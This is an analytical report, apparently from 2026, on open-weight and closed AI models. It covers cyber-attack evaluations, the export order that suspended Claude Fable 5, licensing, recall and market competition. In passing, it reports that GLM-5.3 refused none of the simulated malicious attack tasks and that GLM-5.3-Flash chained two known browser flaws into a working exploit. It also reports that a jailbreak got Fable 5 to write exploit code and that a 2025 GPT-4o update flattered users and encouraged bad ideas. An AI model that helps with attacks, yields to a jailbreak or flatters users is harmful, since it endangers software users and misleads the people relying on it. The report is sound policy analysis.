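The gap is wider in an independent test by the security company Irregular, which ran the published weights through 13 simulated attacks made of many dependent steps. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 scenarios in one separate Irregular evaluation and 12 of 12 in another, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scenarios may not have been equally hard, but the difference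 is too large to dismiss. GLM-5.3 can build an attack on a single flaw about as well as Anthropic's model from April, but it is much less reliable in long operations.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had partly memorised the open-source programs it was supposed to find flaws in. Code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Z.ai had removed the programs' version history and restricted internet access in its own CyberGym test, but neither step removes what a model memorised in training. Scores on known flaws may therefore overstate how well a model finds new ones. Memorisation affects closed models too, and it doesn't explain the new flaws that Anthropic's researchers found.

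The two-week delay seems to have done little to hinder attackers. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but these run on its own servers. The public release did include the model's training to reject malicious tasks, but the model refused none in Irregular's test.

### The gap as warning time

If open-weight models reach each level of hacking skill a few months after closed ones, defenders can use those months to find and fix the flaws an attacker with the open model would look for. AISI describes its figure of four to seven months as a short window for this work. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos Preview from the public but let trusted defenders use it through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the project found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

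After someone finds a flaw, somebody must write a fix and every user must install it. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If defenders find a flaw on the first day of a four-month window and the maker takes the full 90 days, users have about 30 days left to install the fix. With a seven-month window, they have about 120. A phone that updates itself overnight doesn't need even 30 days, but an old hospital scanner or factory controller may not have the fix after 120.

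The real window was close to the short end. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai scheduled the release of the GLM-5.3 weights for the end of August, less than five months later. Z.ai's own figures suggest that much work remained at that point. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. As of 14 August, they had publicly disclosed 53 of them, about 2%, and were keeping the rest secret while they notified the projects.

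Some of the secret flaws may already have had fixes, and an attacker would still have to find the rest. The flaws' severity is also unclear, because My Big Plunge counts 1,097 as medium to high, while Axios describes over 1,000 as critical and high. Even so, Z.ai planned to leave two weeks between announcing that thousands were still under embargo and releasing a model that could help find such flaws.

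Defenders may have only hours to fix a flaw that is already public. A published patch shows attackers what was wrong, and anyone who has not installed it is exposed. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with public weights, the public information about a recent Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working attack. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researchers were experts who knew which flaws to choose, so an ordinary criminal might need longer or fail. But the lead that closed models have does not protect a company that takes a month to install browser updates.

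The warning-time argument therefore holds for unpublished flaws, provided that defenders have the better model and maintainers can keep up with fixes. It has little bearing on slow updating, which was a problem long before language models and gets worse as attacks become easier.

The length of the window can also change. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, a longer gap than AISI's best result. AISI warns that its measurement doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

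By late October, the volume of disclosures had become news. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes a wave of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". He cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain and takes this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were being drawn into patching. But attackers may have found some of the flaws first, since a rise in disclosures shows only that people are finding more of them.

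### Whether wide access helps defenders more

The companies and organisations that signed the open letter of 24 July 2026 think wide access makes people safer. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) prints the letter with its signatories, who include Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. Their security argument has three stated premises, and it needs a fourth to reach its conclusion:

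1. Attackers use advanced AI.
2. Defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to attacks.
3. Open weights give such models to many more defenders.
4. When both sides have the same model, defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

The first premise is well supported. The espionage campaign used Claude, and Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August.

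Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July after closed models had refused to help, which supports the second and third. However, defenders don't always need open weights. Project Glasswing produced its 10,000 findings with a closed model that the public could not use. But it reached only organisations that Anthropic had chosen, and the maintainer of a small open-source project is unlikely to be among them. A free model may be the only strong one available to such people.

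The fourth premise is the doubtful one. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them, but that defenders can examine their own systems from the inside, layer their protections and search for flaws before anyone attacks. Existing tools also reduce the risk a new model adds. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos.

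The 2026 results suggest that a public release helps some defenders, but not all, more than it helps their attackers. A browser maker that scans its code with GLM-5.3 and updates its users automatically probably gains more than its attackers. The owner of an old router may never hear about a flaw and so gains almost nothing from the model, while attackers can break in more easily.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the premise most strongly for biology. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, he agrees that open weights widen access and strengthen some competition. But he thinks it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more. His argument is that:

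1. A sufficiently capable model may let somebody quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials.
2. Defending people against such a virus takes years even when it goes well, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines.
3. Nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public.

The second and third premises are hard to dispute. Software makers can copy a patch to a billion machines at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. If the first premise is true of a model, defenders would not catch up in time even with the same model.

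There is little evidence so far that language models make biological attacks easier. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not give significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for such an attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since growing and handling a virus takes practical skill.

The most direct evidence on practical skill comes from a trial that randomly assigned novices to do laboratory work with or without language models. Those who had the models gained little. This counts against the fear that anyone with a chatbot can already make a virus, and it is better evidence than a test of a model's knowledge because the trial measured what people managed to do.

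But the models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and no comparable published trial covers models from 2026. If open-weight models trail proprietary ones by four to six months, the best ones now available are well ahead of those the novices used. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists. They are a different threat under the first of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, because they already have the practical skill that novices lack and might need only an occasional answer from a model.

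CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models it tested, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker but not that the model could help anyone make a weapon. Amodei wants developers to answer such questions by testing capable models, open and closed, before release. A test of what a model can tell a trained biologist would give more direct evidence about his first premise than any result published so far.

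## Who can withdraw, change or restrict a model in use

Testing before release is especially important for open weights because nobody can take them back afterwards. The company that hosts a model keeps control of it and can repair a fault or ban a criminal at any time, but it can also withdraw the model from customers who have built their work around it. A government used that control in June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for all customers worldwide.

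### Seven powers over a running model

A customer depends on whoever can retire or change a model, refuse service, forbid a use, block a country, raise the price or read the prompts. In the table, "on paper" means the developer has a right under the licence that it may struggle to enforce.

| Power | Closed model on its developer's service | Closed model through a cloud partner | Open-weight model at an outside host | Self-hosting |
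|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retire the model | Developer | Developer or cloud company | Host, for its own service | User |
| Change it | Developer | Developer; the cloud company can change how it runs | Host | User |
| Refuse a customer | Developer | Either company | Host | Nobody, though a firm that rents out chips can refuse |
| Forbid a use | Developer | Either company | Host; the developer on paper | The developer on paper |
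| Block a country | Developer | Either company | Host; the developer on paper | The developer on paper; chip suppliers |
| Raise the price | Developer | Either company | Host, if rivals don't undercut it | Suppliers of chips and power |
| Read the prompts | Developer | Cloud company; the developer if the contract allows | Host | User; perhaps the owner of rented machines |

When a customer buys a closed model through a cloud company, that company can also refuse to serve them, and the developer keeps most of its own powers. An outside host of an open-weight model has nearly as much power over its service as a closed developer, and it too can change the model without notice. Its customers are better protected only because they can move to another host and keep the same model.

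Governments hold none of these powers directly. They can, however, order any host within their reach to use them.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had yet applied, many of them meant to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

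According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

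The order did not cover American users, yet they lost the models too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Many requests also come from programs, such as a company's coding tool, and normally identify the company's account rather than the employee who typed the question. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everybody, leaving Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models online.

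The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If the danger was what the Amazon researchers had shown, switching off Fable 5 did little to reduce it.

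Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted its product restored. The government has given less detail in public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reports. Pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later, stricter ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, though the department may have known of risks it did not publish.

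The legal basis was also doubtful. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce applied this rule to people who only send prompts and receive answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies had relied on the same bureau's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to conclude that remote use of software is not an export.

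Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers distillation the government's best available reply. A foreign laboratory could send Fable 5 huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay responds that people can, with much effort, reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat an export either.

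Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before any court could settle the question. The weakness of the legal case for the controls did not help customers in the meantime, because a company with a known address and a business to protect will usually obey an order before challenging it.

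### How the shutdown ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day. Buying through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had not protected customers from the order, and they waited longer to get the model back.

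When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Anthropic now passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing capacity for testing. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

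On the day of the second letter, a developer other than Anthropic said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a second model that the administration restricted.

### How customers and foreign governments reacted

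Customers first had to find out where they were using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check aliases and fallback settings, because a sales platform or coding tool may adopt the newest model automatically. Such a tool could fail even if nobody at the company had chosen Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute, but a firm in a regulated industry might need to repeat its checks before relying on it.

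European executives were more troubled by the precedent. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said an American cut-off was an idea that "almost nobody took seriously until this weekend" (Birchall, 2026, *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*). He also said businesses had no ready alternative. Mistral, the French developer that many politicians named, trails its American rivals.

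Politicians reacted within days. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the British member of parliament Al Carns says that hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost access. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing capacity with countries such as Canada and Australia. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, France's official AI advisory body, saw the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

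European officials agreed more about the problem than about how to solve it. The European Commission had announced its own plan on 3 June, before the order. The plan aimed for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services and AI over a decade, but the Commission had not decided how to finance it, and only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet the plan's strong European standard. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, argued for smaller models that need less computing power. She doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth a race.

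It is uncertain whether many businesses will pay for independence. Birchall cites research by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in home markets, while 43% still put cost and performance first. Birchall presents these figures as showing attitudes before the shutdown, so they cannot show how much it changed opinions.

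Rivals used the episode to promote their own models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June and advertised it as free of borders, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model that offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that neither was a coincidence. They can be right only about the timing and the advertising, since Z.ai must have trained its model well before the letter arrived. Their more interesting example is the American defence contractor Palantir, which advised customers around the world to use open weights to control their own fate.

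### Cursor, GPT-4o and the Department of War

Most restrictions on a hosted model come from its developer and follow from a contract. Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI models from several companies, came close to losing OpenAI's models after SpaceX, owned by Elon Musk, bought the company behind it. SpaceX completed the $60 billion stock deal in August 2026 (Shah and Kalia, 2026). OpenAI's contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. On 28 August, OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November and said it would supply no future models (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). It said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because other companies owned by Musk had broken them.

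OpenAI did not carry out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended access without naming a new date, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes OpenAI's GPT-6 models, among them Astra, and stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company published the financial terms, and OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public.

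Developers who used Cursor had 76 days' notice, compared with Anthropic's 90 minutes. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that they could also have kept using supported models despite the ban by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own API key. But they had no part in the contract or the dispute, and for three months they could not know whether Cursor would keep its models.

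Users most often lose access to a closed model because its provider retires it. GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the way it talked, and within days OpenAI gave it back to paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

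OpenAI had a fair reason to stop offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT, since keeping an old model loaded ties up chips that other customers could use. Programs could still call the model through the API for the time being. But no other company could take on the users who lost access, because only OpenAI and its cloud partner had the weights. If the weights had been open, another host could have kept the model running for as long as enough people paid.

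Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, was over whether Anthropic could forbid certain uses of its model. The department had been using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of military contracts. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain-risk designation while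 that case continued.

The department argued that elected governments and the law, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses its tools. Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. An open-weight model would have settled the dispute in the department's favour, since the department could have run it on its own machines for either purpose with no supplier able to refuse.

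The quarrel also affected how people interpreted the June order. Birchall suggests the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". Nothing published so far proves this, and Kessler's account contradicts it.

### What holding the weights secures

At four bits per weight, GLM-5.2 fits in a file of about 377 gigabytes. An organisation that keeps this file, a working engine and enough chips can go on using exactly the same model for as long as the hardware lasts. Nobody else can retire it, change it or read the prompts. Without the engine and chips, the file gives the organisation much less protection.

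The organisation still needs chips, and most organisations would have to rent them to run a model the size of Kimi K3. Nolan reports that the EU depends on suppliers outside its borders for 70% of its cloud computing. A German company that replaces Claude with GLM on an American cloud still depends on an American company that could receive an order from Washington, but that company is now the cloud provider instead of Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that if Commerce can treat remote use of a model as an export, the same reasoning could apply to many other cloud services.

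Keeping an open model in reserve is cheaper than running it all the time. At the Pegatron study's price for the chips that ran GLM-5.2, 18 days of continuous use would cost $6,912, which a medium-sized company could afford to get through a shutdown like June's. The company would need to have tested its prompts and tools on the reserve model beforehand, and it would be looking for chips at the same time as many other customers who had lost access.

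The weights don't improve on their own. The developer may publish a better version, or it may stop releasing weights, as Meta did when it sold Muse Spark only as a service. The owner can fine-tune the old model, but few organisations can do this well enough to keep up with newer models. Old models may also run badly on new chips if nobody writes fast kernels for them. An owner can keep an old engine running on old chips, but must then fix the engine's security faults without much help.

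All of this takes staff who can diagnose a server failure at night. Warner therefore describes independence as a matter of degree and advises businesses to control the parts that matter most to them. A hospital, for example, might run a small model on its own machines to summarise patient records while still paying for a closed model for less urgent work.

### Licences as a means of control

A developer that publishes weights can still set conditions on their use. The common licences differ greatly in how much they ask.

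| Licence | Example | Main conditions | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | GLM-5.2 | Keep the copyright notice | The text has no clause for this |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss | Keep the notices and mark changed files | No, except that a user who sues over patents in the work loses its patent licence |
| Llama community licence | Llama 4 | Obey Meta's list of forbidden uses, display "Built with Llama", and ask Meta for a separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Yes, if the user breaks the terms; the user must then delete the model |
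| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | Display the model's name in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The text has no clause for this |

The Llama licence gives Meta, on paper, several of the powers that a closed developer holds. Meta can refuse to license the models to its largest rivals, because companies with more than 700 million users need its permission. Llama 4's terms also give no rights to companies based in the European Union, although Europeans may use products that others build with the model.

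Moonshot has moved in the same direction. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* describes Kimi K3's licence as more restrictive than K2's. Alibaba split its terms by size, releasing the version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion weights under Apache and the one with 2.4 trillion under a licence that restricts commercial use. Developers probably restrict their largest models because other hosts could sell access to them in competition with the developer's own API. Hardly any customers can run a model of that size themselves, so their freedom to leave a provider depends on having several hosts to choose from, and a strict licence can reduce that number.

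Releasing a new version of a model under a different licence doesn't affect people who already have the old one. Anyone who obtained GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence may keep using and sharing it, whatever licence Z.ai chooses for later versions.

After someone downloads a model, the developer can write to a company that breaks the terms, sue it, or ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove unauthorised copies. These steps work best against large businesses, which have lawyers and a reputation to lose. They do little to stop an anonymous user or a foreign army, as the alleged Chinese military use of Llama suggests. The developer cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, so it may never learn of a breach.

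Even a lawsuit could fail because, as RedMonk notes, the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights, which are calculated by a computer rather than written by a person. If it doesn't, a licence may bind only people who agreed to it, which may not include someone who got the file from a friend. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, has written a licence called OpenMDW specifically for models, and Nvidia uses it for 19 of its models. Such a licence can make permissions clearer, but it doesn't help developers discover misuse.

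### Recall when a fault appears

The ability to withdraw a model, which alarmed Anthropic's customers in June, also lets a host correct its mistakes. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage bad ideas, OpenAI restored the earlier version within days, and users didn't have to install anything. Anthropic's new classifier likewise covered every Fable 5 customer as soon as the model returned. Z.ai could not make such changes to copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

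The power to recall a model has drawbacks even when nobody abuses it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks and repair the safeguards, a change that it says hurts its relationship with customers. A host that kept no data would find faults later, so a business that cannot let another company store its documents for a month must give up some of this protection.

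There is also no agreed test of when a fault is bad enough to justify a recall. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models produced the same results in Anthropic's tests. A method that let a novice attack power grids would score high.

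Such a scale would help only if the people with the power to recall a model used it. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It objects that the June order met none of these conditions. A slower process would benefit Anthropic commercially, but it would also benefit its customers, who had no hearing or warning in June.

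## Competition, concentration and the interests on each side

Customers who lost Fable 5 in June could not buy the same model elsewhere, because Anthropic and its cloud partners held every authorised copy and stopped serving it. A sole seller can also set its own price. Publishing the weights ends that control, since any company with enough chips can then sell the model. Many companies gain from this and some lose, and a dispute over possible US restrictions made their interests public in July 2026.

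### How rival hosts lower a price

The $24-an-hour machine in the earlier cost example can generate 36 million tokens an hour, so a host that keeps it half busy spends $1.33 per million tokens. If that host charges $3, a competitor with the same weights can charge $2.50 and still make a profit, and another can then offer $2. Prices fall until they barely cover the costs of the busiest hosts. A host that keeps its machines 80% busy spends $0.83 per million tokens and can undercut the rest indefinitely. Hosts with idle machines may even sell below cost for a while, because they owe the rent anyway.

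*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, describes competition between hosts in the same way but gives no price data. In data from AI Ping, the Chinese routing company, most hosts' list prices stayed close to the developer's, but choosing among hosts cut the bill for one set of requests by 38%. Competition seems to lower prices towards the cost of computing but not all the way, probably because customers also pay for speed and reliability. The effect should be weaker for a model as large as Kimi K3, because few hosts have the servers to run it.

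No other company can sell a closed developer's model for less, so only competition from the next-best model limits its price. That limit is weak when customers don't see the two models as interchangeable.

Customers who accept a substitute have mostly chosen Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. On OpenRouter, Chinese developers' share of tokens passed 45% in April 2026. The institute attributes this largely to price and warns that buyers take on other risks. It cites a 2025 CAISI test in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model in the test, so open weights do not explain the difference.

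### Who gains when models are cheap

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like cars and fuel. A fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Chips, cloud services and applications are complements of language models.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a closed developer charges $10 for a batch of tokens and spends $2 of it on chips. Hosts of an equally good open model charge $2.50 for the same batch and also spend $2 on chips. If the lower price leads customers to buy four times as many tokens, they still spend $10, but $8 of it now pays for chips instead of $2.

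| Type of firm | Examples | What cheap open models do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Nvidia, AMD | Create more buyers of chips |
| Cloud company | Amazon, Microsoft | Add models to sell and reduce dependence on one developer |
| Specialist host | Together AI, Fireworks | Provide a product that the host did not pay to train |
| Application firm | Replit, Perplexity | Lower the bill for tokens and give a choice of suppliers |
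| Investor in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Reduce the money a start-up needs |
| Closed developer | Anthropic, OpenAI | Take away customers who don't need the best model |

Nvidia has a further reason to want many buyers. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that when many companies train and run models, none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, says he leaves Google out of the essay on purpose. 吕 (2026) reports in the Chinese business press article *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that Nvidia announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, partly to make its hardware the industry standard.

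Microsoft has interests on both sides. 吕 describes it as OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out computing for open models, which protects it from depending on a single closed supplier. Amazon sells Claude on Bedrock, but Bedrock also sells open-weight models, according to The State of AI, so anything that shrinks the catalogue is bad for Amazon. Small companies have more at stake than either. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, called a ban on open-weight models an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

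### Kimi K3 and the open letter

Just Security reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at a much lower price than comparable American models, and published its weights on 27 July. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, early rankings placed K3 third on the Artificial Analysis index, second on the Vals AI index and first in a public contest for website code. Moonshot said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

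Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some US officials were again pushing to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had stopped them in 2025, but some of those colleagues had since left. The push worried companies with no interest in China because, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same.

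On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both developers were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, Microsoft and 24 other organisations published the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. Raymond (2026), in *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り*, reported about 50 signatories by 27 July, including OpenAI and Google, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August.

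The signatories argue that open weights let many organisations build on strong models without training their own, and that the resulting competition extends to cloud services, chips and applications. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared data sets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign. Amodei published Anthropic's reply on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous abilities are a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals or foreign armies, he argued, though it would protect American developers from competition. He made three proposals of his own:

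1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Act against distillation on an industrial scale.
3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has. He adds that such a government could train the most dangerous model in secret and never publish it, so this worry doesn't depend on whether Chinese companies release their weights.

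### Where the two sides disagree about competition

Amodei accepts much of the letter's economic argument. He agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". The two sides also agree that targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with distillation.

The signatories and Amodei disagree about how far open weights can spread power. The signatories say that open weights keep the gains of AI from ending up "in a few hands". In an August post on X, Amodei replied to this kind of argument that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules, because the best models need the most compute. He argued that open weights only move some of the power to whoever owns the most chips, roughly the same leading developers and perhaps the hardware companies.

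He is largely right about models the size of K3, which few customers can run themselves, but wrong about small models, some of which need only a single gaming graphics card. Even for the largest models, a dozen competing hosts are better for customers than one seller. The hosts would still depend on a few chip suppliers, and the letter's signatories, who include the biggest of those suppliers, propose nothing to change that.

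The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested before release. The two positions conflict most over biology, where waiting for a demonstrated harm could mean waiting for an epidemic. Some signatories may be closer to Amodei's position than the letter suggests. OpenAI, for example, told Axios that it wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly.

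### Whether safety arguments protect closed developers

Some of Amodei's critics believe his warnings serve Anthropic's business. NDTV (2026) reports that on 22 November Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, accused him of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". David Sacks calls Anthropic's strategy regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks predicts in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side, that a testing agency would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle offices known for their queues, and that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers moved ahead.

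Anthropic has an obvious financial motive, because it loses revenue whenever a customer switches to K3. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and its revenue reached a reported rate of $65 billion a year (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. According to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, the company had repeatedly warned investors before the sale that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests.

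LeCun's version of the charge goes too far. NDTV notes that Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that open-source AI was good for most fields of science and that the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks. He rejected a ban in writing in 2026.

The rules that Anthropic supports also tend to spare small companies. Amodei says that California's law SB 53, which Anthropic backed, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and that Anthropic objected when an earlier bill set the threshold lower. He wants stricter tests for the leading models than for those catching up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes limits on the pace of development. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor. That would most slow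 the leaders, including Anthropic, which plans to test a 14-day wait on itself and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

These rules might still burden the large developers less than Amodei suggests. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports the proposals but doubts that anyone could write risk-report requirements that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one.

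The critics have a stronger case on chips and distillation, because those two proposals place almost no burden on Anthropic and would slow the Chinese developers behind the strongest open-weight models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that in November Amodei also asked the government to cut off remote access from China to data centres. But someone who sincerely feared the Chinese state would ask for the same things, so his motive can't be inferred from the proposals.

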